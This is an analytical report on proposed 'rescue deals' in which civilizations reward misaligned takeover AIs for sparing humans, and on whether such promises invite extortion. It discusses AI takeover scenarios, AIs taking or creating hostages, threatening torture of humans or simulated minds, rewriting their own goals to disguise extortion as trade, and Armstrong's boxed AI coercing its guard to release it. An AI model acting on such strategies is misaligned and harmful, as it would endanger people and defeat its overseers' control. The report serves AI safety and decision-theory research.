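# Extortion and commitment races in promises to reward AIs that spare humans

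## What is the promise to reward an AI that spares humans?

A rescue deal is a proposed bargain between a civilization that has kept control of its AI and an AI elsewhere that has escaped control. The civilization, called the payer, gives the AI resources if the AI has taken over its own world and left the humans there alive. The payer might be a future humanity, an alien species, or an aligned AI (one that does what its makers intended) acting for either of them. The other AI, called the takeover AI because it controls its world and what happens to the humans in it, is misaligned, meaning that it has goals its makers never intended. The two sides usually cannot communicate. They may be in different branches of the universe or too far apart for a signal ever to cross, or the takeover AI may be in a simulation that the payer runs.

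People who work on AI risk have developed the idea mostly in forum posts and comment threads, drawing on decision theory and bargaining theory. The idea is attractive because a takeover AI would gain very little by killing everyone, so a small reward might be enough to prevent it. The worry is that a civilization known to reward AIs for sparing humans has revealed what it cares about, and an AI might threaten humans to collect the reward. That would be extortion, which means demanding a reward for not doing a harm that one would have no reason to do if nobody gave such rewards. Whether the promise encourages extortion depends on exactly what the civilization rewards. David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) gives the fullest account of that.

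### Matolcsi's proposal

Matolcsi proposes that if humanity builds an aligned superintelligence and settles a large part of the universe, it should spend a small fraction of its wealth on simulating societies that are about to build advanced AI. The simulations need to fool only a young AI, one that can take over a planet but hasn't had time to build far more capable successors. If no computer simulation can do this, humanity could set aside real planets, let life evolve on them and watch from hiding.

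In some of these worlds a misaligned AI takes over, and the payer observes what it does next. To earn the reward, the AI must first secure the planet so that no rival AI appears, while otherwise doing the humans no harm. It must then rewrite its own code so that neither it nor its successors will ever harm them. It must let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, stepping in only to keep them from wiping themselves out. It must act before it becomes smart enough to work out whether its world is a simulation, and without running tests to find out.

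If the AI does all this, the payer's own superintelligence checks the rewritten code. The payer then reveals itself and gives the AI ten planets in the real universe, to use as it likes as long as it doesn't torture sentient beings. If the AI harms the humans, or starts testing its world first, the payer stops it and gives it at most a server to run on.

The early deadline matters in worlds that are not simulations. As the AI colonizes space in such a world, it grows steadily more confident that its world is real, since nobody would bother to simulate so much space. By then it has already bound itself, so the humans on Earth stay safe.

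Matolcsi also suggests rough sizes for the reward. An AI that leaves humanity alone would get ten planets, minus a deduction proportional to the number of people it killed while taking over. An AI that permanently leaves only some humans alive and free would still get two, as would one that killed everybody but kept them running as faithful digital copies. Improvements to Earth that its inhabitants don't mind could earn ten more. He says the figure of ten is made up, and he would base the real one on how much an AI gives up by sparing humans.

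The rescue deal does not require humans to trust an AI's promise, unlike a bargain between people today and the AI they are building. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject that kind of bargain in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that humans cannot tell a real commitment from a false one by inspecting an AI, and that once the AI becomes a superintelligence, it has no reason to keep its side. Two superintelligences that can read each other's workings could make such a deal binding. In the rescue deal, the payer has its own superintelligence and pays only after checking. The doubt is about whether the payer will keep its promise, and there is a separate dispute over whether anyone alive now can or should bind a future civilization to pay.

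Matolcsi does not claim that the idea is new. On the blog that carries *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), Rolf Nelson wrote in 2007 about how to influence a rogue AI over which one has no power, which he called the AI deterrence problem. He suggested persuading the AI that it may be living in a simulation run by a powerful friend of humanity, who will reward it for kindness and punish it for cruelty. Nelson thought this had a small chance of success but, given the stakes, was perhaps worth trying. The philosopher Nick Bostrom touched on the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) under the name "anthropic capture", which the EA Forum, a discussion site, defines as a way of controlling an AI that thinks it might be in a simulation and so tries to please its simulators. Matolcsi drops the punishment. He wants every AI he creates to be better off for having existed, partly for moral reasons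 and partly so that the offer won't count as a threat.

### Why a takeover AI might accept

The argument does not rely on the AI being kind or grateful. Its standard example is the paperclipper, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022), Soares insists that such an AI cooperates only when cooperating gets it more paperclips. Matolcsi, who wrote partly in answer to that post, accepts this condition.

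In his version, an AI that spares the humans gives up one planet if its world is real and gains ten if it is in a payer's simulation. If the AI assigns probability *p* to being in such a simulation, its expected gain from sparing them is 10*p* − (1 − *p*) planets, which is positive when *p* is above 1/11, or about 9 percent.

The more simulations payers run, the higher *p* might be. In the comments under his post, Matolcsi imagines that half of all civilizations align their AI and that each of these runs two simulations of a takeover. There are then two simulated takeovers for every real one, and a young AI that can't tell them apart should put its chance of being in a simulation at two thirds. Sparing the humans would be worth a little over six planets to it on average.

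Soares and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research who broadly supports the proposal, both objected to this way of counting. They argued that the number of simulations doesn't matter to an AI that reasons consistently and always wants more resources. Such an AI would choose the policy that produces the most paperclips across all the worlds in which an AI like it faces this choice, so only the total reward matters. Matolcsi agreed that, to such an AI, a million simulations at ten planets each are worth the same as one accurate prediction rewarded with ten million planets. He kept the simulations because the first AI to take over might not reason so consistently, and a high chance of being in a simulation might persuade it where a more abstract argument would not. He also thinks it quite plausible that the AI would dismiss talk of simulators it has never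 seen and kill everyone anyway.

### The deal as trade and as insurance

Without the simulations, the promise is a form of acausal trade, an exchange between parties that cannot communicate, in which each acts on its prediction of how the other would act. The party offering the reward predicts which takeover AIs would spare their humans in the hope of being rewarded, and devotes some resources in its own world to what those AIs want. The takeover AI spares its humans because it predicts that such parties exist.

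Writers usually describe the promise using the many-worlds picture of quantum mechanics, where history keeps splitting into branches, each with a weight that acts as its probability. Greenblatt gives an example with two universes of equal weight. The AI gives up less than a hundred-millionth of the universe it controls to keep its humans alive, and in return it gets a millionth of the other universe. It ends up with slightly more than one universe, so an AI that only wants paperclips should take the offer.

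Both sides can gain because they value planets differently. A paperclipper values any planet's worth of matter equally, while many people would give up ten empty planets to save an inhabited one. Matolcsi admits that this is a bad trade for a total utilitarian, who wants as much well-being in the universe as possible, but he expects enough people with more ordinary attachments to provide the reward.

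Whoever gives the reward also doesn't need to know which AI killed which humans. Soares had pointed out that misaligned AIs might want very different things, such as paperclips in one branch and giant gold obelisks in another. Matolcsi answers that the rewarder can pick an AI at random from the range that a civilization like ours might build, and provide whatever that AI values. Each kind of AI then makes up about the same proportion of the AIs rewarded as of the AIs that take over, so it can count on its share of the reward.

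Why a civilization would pay is still a puzzle. By the time it is rich enough to do so, its own people are safe, and the payment can't change anything that has happened to them. It might pay out of concern for strangers. Updateless decision theory gives another reason. Under this theory, an agent should follow the policy that looked best before it learned which situation it is in. Before a civilization knows whether it will manage to align its AI, "pay if we succeed" may look like an excellent policy, provided that other civilizations in the same position reason the same way and would pay on its behalf if it failed. The civilization should then, according to the theory, still pay after it succeeds, just as a homeowner owes the insurance premium in a year without a fire.

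Greenblatt illustrates the insurance version with three inhabited planets of equal weight. Each has an even chance of losing control to an AI, independently of the others, and its inhabitants would give at most a thousandth of their future resources to avoid dying. They agree that any planet that keeps control will pay the AIs that took over other planets to spare the people there. The agreement lowers each population's chance of dying from one in two to one in eight, because a population now dies only if all three planets lose control.

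Soares replied that the pool works only if its members don't know their own prospects. Competent civilizations can refine their estimates by thinking a little longer, and nobody would share cancer insurance with a lifelong smoker who already has a large throat tumor, though they might give him charity. Greenblatt answered that people would want to join the pool at age ten, before any of them had started smoking, and that updateless reasoning judges the policy from that standpoint. They did not settle how much a civilization can know about itself and still count as being behind the veil of ignorance. Matolcsi later said that if he wrote the post again, he would put more emphasis on insurance among young civilizations, though he expected this insurance to look much like his original scheme in practice.

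### What sparing humans costs

Every version of the deal requires that sparing humans take only a small share of the AI's resources, and published estimates of that share are tiny. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Greenblatt argues that the AI would lose resources mainly through delay, because keeping the planet livable would slow its industrial expansion. He thinks the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year, and he puts the loss at well under a billionth of the resources the AI will eventually reach. Keeping people only as digital copies might take closer to a trillionth. In an earlier comment on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing humans. He noted that a trillionth of what humanity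 has today comes to about $100 a year.

Matolcsi instead looked for an upper bound on the loss from delay. He cites the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that a year's delay puts about one part in five billion of the reachable universe permanently out of reach, because space is expanding. The loss could be larger if rival alien civilizations reach places first. But the nearest are probably at least a hundred million light years away, or they would be here already, so he concludes that a year's delay loses at most a hundred-millionth of the reachable universe. The two estimates are reasonably consistent. At Matolcsi's maximum rate, a month's delay loses a little less than a billionth, and far less if there are no alien rivals.

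These figures apply to an AI that is already secure and in no particular hurry. Greenblatt lists cases where a small incentive would not be enough, such as an AI that heavily discounts the future, or several AIs in an industrial race where a month's delay means losing. Killing people might also help an AI take over. Matolcsi's reward would do little to prevent that, since a few planets are worth far less to the AI than a better chance at the universe. The deal mainly concerns how an AI treats humans after it has taken over.

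To follow the incentives in the rest of this report, suppose that sparing its humans takes 1 unit of the takeover AI's resources, and that the payer would give up to 1,000 units to have them live. This ratio is an assumption, but not a far-fetched one, since it would follow if sparing humans took a billionth of a universe and the payer offered a millionth, the share in Greenblatt's example. Suppose also that paying worlds and takeover worlds have equal weight. Then any payment between 1 and 1,000 units leaves both sides better off. If the payment is 10 units, the AI gains 9 and the payer gives 990 fewer than it was willing to. The total gain is 999 units for any payment in that range, and these assumptions don't determine who should get most of it.

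Assuming that paying worlds and takeover worlds have equal weight favors a deal. If there is one paying world for every hundred takeover worlds, the AI has to discount the payment a hundredfold, so it will spare its humans only for more than 100 units. At one in a thousand, the payer's whole 1,000 units would just cover the AI's cost. If paying worlds are rarer still, there is no deal unless the payer raises its limit. It might well do so, because each payment protects more worlds when payers are rare, but it can't offer more than it owns.

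According to Soares, if humans survive in 1/*X* of reality and offer 1/*Y* of their universe, the offer is worth taking only if 1/(*X* × *Y*) of a universe is more than the AI gives up by sparing humans. Greenblatt guesses, conservatively by his account, that evolved life of every kind controls about 1 percent of reality and would use a millionth of that to save others, which comes to a hundred-millionth of a universe. That is more than ten times his estimate of what the AI would give up, but no more than Matolcsi's upper bound on the loss from a full year's delay.

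### Soares's doubts

Soares doubts that the payers are anywhere near rich enough. Being 20 percent confident that humanity will succeed doesn't mean that it succeeds in 20 percent of branches, because facts nobody has discovered yet may already have fixed the outcome. If a failing civilization is 75 even-odds quantum accidents away from success, its surviving branches have so little weight (1 part in 2<sup>75</sup>) that everything they own would hardly buy the losers a single star. He grants that there are many more survivors in branches that split off decades ago, but those survivors are different people with many more doomed populations to care about. Including aliens helps only if their failures are independent of ours, and Soares suspects that they are strongly correlated. In the three-planet example, if all the planets succeed or fail together, the insurance never pays out and everyone's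 risk stays at one half. Greenblatt thinks that even if alignment is very hard, more than one in a thousand civilizations that look about as competent as ours would keep control, and that this would be enough to rescue the others. Both are guessing, and they disagree so widely because little is known about the weight of paying worlds.

Soares also expects other AIs and aliens to make competing offers to a takeover AI, and he thinks the most likely buyers of human minds are aliens that the AI meets later in its own universe. Matolcsi doubts that many of them would outbid humanity for Earth in particular. Soares had also argued that payers would waste nearly everything on AIs that never existed, because they couldn't tell the civilizations that really arose and fell from the far larger number that merely might have. Matolcsi answered that a payer could watch the evolved life in its own region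 and wait until some species was about to launch a misaligned AI. Even a payer that knew much less about what exists could make a worthwhile offer, so long as its simulations were convincing, because AIs that accept such offers end up controlling more in total. Soares withdrew the argument and conceded that the share of aliens who would pay to honor such a bargain, rather than on a whim, is not vanishingly small. He still expects the result to be strange more often than pleasant, since some of the buyers would want humans for purposes of their own.

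## When is payment for sparing humans a trade, and when is it extortion?

Whether a payment for sparing humans is a trade or extortion depends on what would have happened if no payment had been possible. The two look much the same to the payer, who hands over 10 units in either case, and the humans live. Nobody observes what would have happened without the possibility of payment, so it has to be inferred, and philosophers who write about coercion have argued for more than fifty years about how to do that.

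### Offers, threats and baselines

The modern discussion began with Robert Nozick's article "Coercion" (1969). On his account, roughly, one person coerces another by credibly announcing that a choice will have unwelcome consequences, so that the other avoids it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* points out that an ordinary offer has the same structure. A robber and a drug company could both propose "your money or your life", but only the robber would be threatening the recipient. To tell the two proposals apart, we need a baseline, which is the situation the recipient would be in without the proposal.

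A proposal is a threat if the outcome the recipient likes less is worse for them than the baseline, and an offer if it isn't. A robber's victim gets hurt if she keeps her purse, and normally she would keep it unharmed, so the robber is threatening her. A travel agent's customer gets no holiday if he doesn't pay, but he wouldn't have got a free one anyway, so the agent is making an offer. When a takeover AI proposes that its humans will die unless someone pays, it is making an offer if they would have died anyway and a threat if they would have lived.

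Nozick described the baseline as the normal or expected course of events, but "expected" can mean either what usually happens or what morality requires. In his encyclopedia entry *Coercion*, Maximilian Kiener calls these the statistical and moral baselines. In Nozick's best-known example, a slave owner who beats his slave every morning proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does him a service. The owner is offering an improvement on the statistical baseline, but he is making a threat relative to the moral baseline, on which nobody beats the slave at all. Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers, and since the slave prefers not to be beaten, the proposal counts as a threat.

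This rule would make every takeover AI an extorter. Payers prefer a baseline on which AIs don't kill people, so even an AI that would have killed everyone only as a side effect of its plans would be making a threat when it asked for payment to spare them. Alan Wertheimer's influential theory has the same implication, because it counts a proposal as a threat if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than they ought to be. This may be the right moral judgment of the AI, but it is a poor guide to what to reward, because a payer who refused on these grounds would save 10 units and the humans would die.

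Other philosophers have looked for a baseline that depends less on moral judgment. According to *Coercion* (2026), a university handout, Harry Frankfurt proposed asking what would have happened without the proposer's intervention. With a takeover AI, the answer depends on whether we remove the AI itself or only its proposal. The humans would be alive if the AI didn't exist, which makes the proposal a threat, but they would be dead if the AI existed and made no proposal, which makes it an offer.

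David Zimmerman, in *Coercive Wage Offers* (1981), argued against a moral baseline and instead asked whether the proposer is keeping the recipient from something better. In his example, a destitute person on an island accepts work for a pittance, and the offer is coercive if the employer has been stopping people from building boats to leave. An AI that has taken over the planet is likewise stopping its humans from saving themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the coercion in such cases lies in blocking the boats, not in the wage offer. That seems right here too. The takeover was coercive, but the AI did it to get the universe and would have done it even if nobody had promised a reward.

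A payer worried about incentives needs to know what its willingness to pay causes, so writers on decision theory ask what the other party would have done if it had believed that nobody would pay. If it would have done the harm anyway, paying it to stop is a trade, but if it would have done no harm, its demand is extortion. A related question is whether the payer would be better off if everyone knew that it never pays. A victim of extortion would be, because threatening it would be pointless, but a customer would not, because nobody would serve it.

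*Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, by Scott Anderson, calls Nozick's account "coercee-focused" because it explains coercion by how the target's situation changes. The decision-theory test also depends on the motives of the party making the demand, so it can distinguish between cases that a moral baseline would treat the same. *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*, a forum discussion, describes someone who will pull a drowning child out of a pond only for $1,000. This feels like blackmail even though he didn't push the child in, because he ought to save the child for nothing. Under the decision-theory test, his demand is extortion if he would have jumped in for free had he known that nobody could pay, but if he would have walked on, it is a monstrous offer to sell a rescue.

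### Four takeover AIs

Suppose, as before, that the AI must use 1 unit of its resources to spare its humans, the payer values their survival at 1,000 units, and the payment is 10 units.

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares describes several ways an AI could kill humans as a by-product of industry. It might burn the biosphere for fuel, or the Earth might freeze after the AI enclosed the sun to capture its energy. The AI might also dismantle humanity to prevent anyone from building a rival superintelligence. Christiano, replying to Soares, thought it more likely that rapid industrial growth would ruin the climate. The AI would do any of these things even if it had never heard of a payer, so paying it to stop is a trade. A payer known to pay ends up 990 units better off than one known to refuse, who gets nothing.

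The AI can complicate the trade by adding a threat. Suppose its factories would have killed everyone quickly, and it now offers to let them live for 10 units but says it will torture them before killing them if it isn't paid. Philosophers call this mix of threat and offer a "throffer". Accepting leaves the payer better off than the baseline of quick deaths, and refusing leaves it worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia's analysis counts a throffer as a threat because it compares the baseline with the outcome the recipient likes less. The payer would be glad to buy the humans' lives, but the AI includes the torture only to frighten the payer.

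An AI that stores human minds because someone may buy them is offering a trade, much as a salvage crew does to a shipowner. Soares expects aliens to buy human minds, which they could do only if the AI had saved people's brain states before killing them, and he finds it plausible that it would. If the AI had expected no buyers, it would have had no reason to keep these records, and no buyer could have revived the people.

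After selling a copy of the stored minds to one buyer, the AI still holds the minds and can sell another copy to the next. It can also threaten to run the copies in misery unless it is paid more, which would be extortion even though storing them was not. If someone who would mistreat the minds bids 50 units, a kind payer has to bid more. The kind payer is just outbidding a rival if the AI would have stored the minds for the cruel buyer alone. But if the AI stored them only because it expected kind payers, their willingness to pay gave the cruel buyer the chance to buy the minds.

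**An AI commits extortion if it would otherwise leave humans alone but threatens them because a payer exists.** Christiano argued that killing humans gains an AI so little that even a tiny preference for or against their survival would decide whether it spares them. Suppose an AI values its humans' survival at 3 units and must give up 1 unit to spare them. It would do so without any reward and be 2 units better off by its own values. Then it learns that payers exist and announces that it will kill everyone unless it gets 10 units. The payer now gets 990 units of value at best, but would have had the full 1,000 for free if the AI had known that nobody would pay.

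Carrying out the threat would leave the AI worse off. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives a simple example with money. Alice and Bob have $10,000 each, and Alice can spend $500 to destroy everything Bob owns. She demands $1,000 for not doing it. If Bob pays, she ends up with $11,000 and he has $9,000. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, she has $9,500 and he has nothing. She would not spend the $500 if she had no prospect of being paid. Similarly, killing the humans would leave this AI 2 units worse off, whereas the industrial AI saves 1 unit by killing them. If harming the humans would leave the AI worse off, that is a sign of extortion, but not proof, because the payer may not know how much the AI cares about its humans.

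An AI with the same mild concern might instead say nothing, spare its humans and collect the reward. It would qualify under Matolcsi's promise, which rewards what the AI does regardless of what it would have done otherwise. The payer would have been 10 units better off without the promise, but the AI has received a windfall without threatening anybody. So a payer can lose by being known to pay without being a victim of extortion.

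**An AI that creates new people in order to threaten them.** If nobody would pay, these people would not exist. A payer known to refuse loses nothing, and one that pays is 10 units poorer with nothing to show for it except that a harm invented for its benefit didn't happen. This is the clearest extortion of the four. (Matolcsi's rule that every AI he creates must end up better off is partly meant to keep his own offer from being a threat of this kind.)

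When an AI has created the people it offers to spare, the payer has to know why it created them to tell trade from extortion. An AI might simulate human history to learn how civilizations develop, planning to delete everyone when it finished. Paying it to keep them running would be a trade. Some payers may think new happy lives are good in themselves. If such a payer values the new people's lives at 20 units and pays 10 to have them treated well, it is better off than if they had never existed. The AI has still practiced extortion if it threatened to make them suffer, because refusing would have left the payer worse off than if the AI had never created them.

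### An AI that changes its own default

An AI can try to make extortion look like trade by changing its own goals. Suppose payers reward only AIs that would otherwise have killed, and the AI that values its humans at 3 units deletes its concern for them. Killing them now saves it 1 unit without sacrificing anything it values, and it can truthfully report that they will die without payment. This is a trade if we apply the test to the AI's new goals. But the AI would not have changed its goals if it had believed that nobody would pay, so the baseline has to be what it would have done before the change. By that standard, it is an extorter. The same holds if it keeps its own goals and builds a successor that doesn't care about humans.

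By its original values, the AI is gambling. If the payer pays, the humans live and the AI gains 12 units (3 for their survival, plus the payment of 10, minus the 1 it spends on sparing them). If the payer refuses, the humans die and the AI gets nothing. Without the change it would have had 2 units for certain, so the gamble is worthwhile if the chance of payment is better than one in six.

In this example, the AI benefits from having a murderous default because the payer rewards only genuine trades. This policy avoids rewarding AIs that would have spared their humans for nothing, but if the payer rewarded every AI that spared its humans, the AI would get its 12 units without changing anything. A flat reward removes this incentive only as long as an AI can't get more than the flat amount by making itself more dangerous. Matolcsi takes a similar precaution in another part of his scheme. If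 a capable AI in one of his simulations chooses not to scheme and lets its developers align it, he would reward it at least as well as one that took over and then handed power to an aligned successor.

Looking back to before the change works only if there was a time when the AI hadn't yet considered payment. An AI that follows updateless decision theory might settle its policy toward payers as soon as it can reason about them, and never have had any other default. The question is then what policy it would have chosen if it had concluded that civilizations never pay. But the AI may reach its conclusion about payers by pure reasoning, much as it would work out a sum, and decision theorists have no agreed method for saying what would follow if such reasoning had come out differently. That makes the test hard to apply in this case, even though its wording is clear.

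### When the payer doesn't know the default

The payer will usually be uncertain what an AI would have done without payment. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt guesses that an AI takeover would kill about half the people alive, on average, with about a 25 percent chance of extinction. These figures aren't the baseline, because he counts payment from aliens or distant civilizations among the reasons an AI might spare people. If nobody would pay, the death toll should be higher, but it's hard to say by how much.

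AIs also have reasons to misrepresent what they want. In a footnote to *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi considers an AI whose great joy is fox-hunting. He suggests giving it thirty planets instead of ten if it hunts only unfeeling robot foxes, with the extra planets making up for the less enjoyable hunting. If the AI really wants to hunt live foxes, this is a trade, since it would have hunted them even without the offer. But any AI that wanted the extra planets would have a reason to claim that it loved fox-hunting.

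If the price is low, the payer doesn't need to know much about any particular AI. Let *f* be the fraction of takeover AIs that would kill their humans if nobody paid, and suppose the payer gives 10 units to every AI that spares them. The payer gains 990 units from each AI that would have killed its humans and loses 10 to each that would have spared them anyway, whether or not that AI made threats. The payer gains overall when 990*f* is more than 10(1 − *f*), which is when *f* is above 1 percent. In general, *f* has to be greater than the price divided by 1,000. This assumes the mix of AIs is fixed, but the promise may change it by giving harmless AIs a reason to make threats.

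### An honest seller with a high price

Suppose the industrial AI, whose humans really would die without payment, refuses 10 units and demands 900, which is 900 times its cost. A payer who agrees is still 100 units better off than if the AI had known that nobody would pay. An AI that would have spared its humans for nothing could make the same demand, and the payer would face the same choice between paying and refusing.

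| Payer's result, in units | AI that would kill anyway | AI that would spare anyway |
|---|---:|---:|
| It pays 900 | 100 | 100 |
| It refuses and the humans die | 0 | 0 |
| The AI had known that nobody would pay | 0 | 1,000 |

The two columns differ only in the last row, which helps explain a disagreement in the comments on Stuart Armstrong's forum post *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*. The post distinguishes extortion from brinkmanship, which is holding out for an extreme share of a deal at the risk of losing it. One reader objected that the payoffs looked identical, leaving no clear distinction. Once someone has made a demand, the payoffs can be identical for the party deciding whether to pay. But the distinction depends on what would have happened if no demand had been worth making, and a table of the choices left after the demand doesn't show that.

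Hard bargaining resembles extortion in that humans may die because of a bargaining tactic. An AI that turns down 10 units for sparing humans, when sparing them would cost it 1, gives up a profit of 9 only because it hopes for more. If it had believed that 10 was the most anyone would pay, it would have accepted. Still, the humans were in danger before the bargaining began, and the payer's willingness to pay gave them a chance they would not otherwise have had. The payer can reasonably object to the price, but it would be worse off if it were known never to pay.

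Some philosophers would nevertheless call the high price coercive. Frankfurt held that a merchant who raises his prices is normally making a poorer offer, but that withholding something can amount to a threat if the buyer badly needs it, can't get it elsewhere and has to pay an unfair price. A takeover AI that demands 900 units for the lives of the only humans on its planet comes close to this description. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses "exploitation" for cases where the stronger party takes most of the gains but didn't cause the other's need. "Exploitation" fits the incentives better than "coercion" here, because refusing all payment wouldn't make this AI any less dangerous.

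What counts as an unfair price is a separate problem. Armstrong expects a broad consensus on fairness to emerge, roughly as an average of different parties' judgments, partly because a target with overly strict standards will lose deals it would have liked to make. A high price also leaves the payer less room for mistakes about whom it is dealing with. At 10 units, paying is worthwhile even if the payer believes that only slightly more than one in a hundred takeover AIs would have killed their humans by default. At 900 units, it would need to believe that more than nine in ten would have done so.

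## How could the promise give an AI a reason to take or create hostages?

The rescue deal is meant to make humans valuable to an AI that would otherwise kill them. But just as kidnappers prefer victims whose families have paid ransoms before, anyone who can endanger humans has more reason to do so if sparing them is known to be rewarded. This includes AIs that would otherwise have left humans alone, and AIs that have no humans yet but could create some.

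Matolcsi's promise offers a specific reward, but a hostage-taker cares more about the most the promiser would be willing to give. An AI can infer from the offer that the promiser expects to gain much more than it gives up. If the promised reward is 10 units and the promiser would give up to 1,000, a successful threat could get the AI some of the other 990.

### Threats against the original humans

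The simplest scheme is to demand payment for the same lives more than once. The AI spares its humans, collects 10 units, and then threatens to kill them unless it gets another 10. If the payer considers each demand separately, it should pay every time, because 10 units is far less than the 1,000 at which it values the lives. The payer's limit therefore doesn't cap the total that the AI can take. After a hundred payments, the payer has given up the full 1,000 units and still has to choose between losing 10 more and losing the humans.

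A payer that expected further demands would refuse the first new one, since paying 10 units would only delay the next. Matolcsi's terms also prevent this, because he pays only after the AI has rewritten its code so that it can never harm the humans. The danger is greater in looser arrangements, such as aliens paying an AI in their own universe to leave its humans alone one century at a time.

An AI can demand more by threatening something worse than death. Suppose the payer would give 1,000 units to have the humans live freely instead of dying, and another 4,000 to have them die instead of suffering prolonged torture. An AI that threatens to kill them can ask for at most 1,000 units, while one that threatens to torture them can ask for up to 5,000. Making the threat of torture takes few extra resources, because the AI has to keep the humans alive anyway to sell their safety.

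The promise could leave people worse off than if nobody had made it. The industrial AI would otherwise kill its humans as a by-product, but the promise leads it to keep them alive, so it could torture them. Let *t* be the probability that an AI which keeps its humans alive because of the promise ends up torturing them over a failed threat. Ignoring the small amount the payer gives up for the reward, the promise does more good than harm when 1,000(1 − *t*) > 4,000*t*, that is, when *t* is below 20 percent. If the payer considers torture 99,000 units worse than death instead of 4,000, *t* has to be below 1 percent.

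Nobody has a good estimate of *t*. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt lists threats among the things that could give an AI an active motive to harm humans, and he thinks they would probably lead to outcomes worse than death. He guesses that, if misaligned AIs take over, active motives of all kinds contribute about an 8 percent chance of many deaths and a 4 percent chance of extinction. These figures also cover AIs that picked up some preference about humans in training, and he gives no separate number for threats. He finds it unclear why anyone would care about harming such a powerless group, though he doesn't rule it out.

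For comparison, Greenblatt estimates about a 25 percent chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, and a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone. By these guesses, the danger that the rescue deal addresses is at least three times as large as all the deliberate dangers combined. But he is mostly counting deaths, and a small chance of something far worse than death could still outweigh a larger chance of death.

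Some threats would happen even without a distant payer, so the promise doesn't create the motive for them. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano suggested that a weak AI might make threats during its takeover, and carry them out, to get humans to back down.

An AI can also increase the number of people at stake. If the reward were 10 units for every eight billion people, an AI that let the population grow tenfold would earn 100 units. Matolcsi's single reward for the whole population avoids this. Even without that rule, the number of physical humans a planet can feed would limit the scheme, but digital people need far fewer resources. If sparing the original population takes 1 unit of resources, Greenblatt's rough figures imply that keeping a digital copy of everyone on Earth would take about 0.001 units.

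### Threats carried out for someone else

The party that profits from a threat need not be the one that holds the humans. Greenblatt mentions that another system might pay a takeover AI to carry out its threats. Suppose an extorter holds no humans but wants 500 units from the payer. It hires a takeover AI to keep its humans alive and to torture them if the payer refuses. The takeover AI could net 9 units honestly by accepting the payer's reward of 10, so the extorter has to offer more, say 12. If the payer gives in, the takeover AI nets 11 units and the extorter nets 488.

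The takeover AI has made no demand of the payer and has only sold a service to the highest bidder. It might have killed its humans if nobody had paid it, so it looks like an honest seller if the payer examines only the takeover AI. The payer also has to ask whether the extorter would have hired the takeover AI if nobody ever gave in to threats, which is harder to answer because the payer may know nothing about the extorter.

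The honest reward gives some protection, because the extorter has to offer the takeover AI more than 10 units. Without the reward, it could hire the AI for slightly more than 1 unit, the amount needed to keep the humans alive. But the difference is small compared with the hundreds of units that a successful threat could bring in. The aliens that Soares expects to buy stored human minds could also be extorters like this. Once a buyer has its own copy, it can make threats without further help from the AI that sold it.

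### Simulated people in Bostrom and Armstrong

Bostrom considers threats against simulated people in *Superintelligence*, as part of his discussion of "mind crime". A very detailed simulation of a human mind might be conscious, so what happens inside a computer could matter morally apart from its effects outside. In his main example, which involves no threat, an AI creates trillions of conscious simulations to study human psychology and destroys them when it has learned enough, as laboratories do with rats. *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading-group guide to this part of the book, lists two other reasons he gives for simulating such minds. An AI might create them for blackmail, or to make people outside unsure whether they are simulated themselves.

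Armstrong had already combined these in a forum post, *The AI in a box boxes you* (2010). Dave is guarding an AI that can communicate only through a text terminal. After failing to persuade him to release it, the AI threatens to create several million perfect, conscious copies of him and torture each for a thousand subjective years unless he lets it out. So far this is an ordinary hostage threat, which works only if Dave cares about his copies. The AI then adds that it will start every copy in exactly the situation Dave was in five minutes ago, replicate his experiences since then, and torture only the copies that decide not to release it. Finally, it asks Dave how certain he is that he is outside the box.

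With this addition, the threat can work even on a guard who cares only about himself. Every copy remembers the same life and faces the same terminal, so Dave cannot tell whether he is the original. If there are three million copies and he thinks he is equally likely to be any of them or the original, his chance of being the original is about one in three million. He should be almost certain that refusing will get him tortured. The philosopher Adam Elga had defended this way of assigning probabilities with a similar case, in which Dr. Evil learns that someone has made a duplicate of him and will torture it unless it surrenders. Elga concluded that Dr. Evil ought to surrender.

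Many readers of Armstrong's post answered that they would reset the machine. An AI that can copy Dave perfectly can also predict that he will reset it, so it has no reason to make the threat. Once he has refused, torturing the copies gains the AI nothing and uses time it could spend planning its next escape. Others suggested ways to repair the threat. The AI could predict Dave's refusal and finish the torture before he reaches the switch, or it could resolve to torture copies of him later if it ever escaped another way.

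One reader suggested that Dave answer with more simulations. He could resolve that if humanity ever builds a friendly superintelligence, he will ask it to create a vast number of copies of him in the same situation and reward those that keep the AI locked up. A computer that fits in a box could produce far fewer copies than a civilization with a galaxy's resources, so Dave should expect the reward. This closely resembles the rescue deal, except that it rewards the guard instead of the AI.

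A takeover AI has escaped its box, though, and could win a contest over who runs more simulations. A commenter on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* pointed out that an AI that conquers its universe can also simulate its younger self, which gives that younger self less reason to fear human simulators. Suppose humanity has a 1 percent chance of keeping control and would run 1,000 simulations if it did. If the AI runs only about 100 in the worlds it wins, a young AI can be about 90 percent sure that it isn't in one of humanity's simulations. Matolcsi replied that running simulations takes relatively few resources, but the AI would also have to outbid humanity for the young AIs' cooperation. He thinks that would be hard because some people would give far more than one planet to save Earth.

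### How creating hostages could pay

A payer who cares about minds wherever they exist is vulnerable to a kind of threat that doesn't work on a paperclipper. In the discussion of Armstrong's post, a commenter noted that nobody can hurt a paperclipper by making a paperclip and then melting it, because the number of paperclips ends up unchanged. An enemy would have to reach the paperclips it already has. But an AI can create people and torture them without leaving its own territory, and each person it tortures makes the universe worse by the payer's values.

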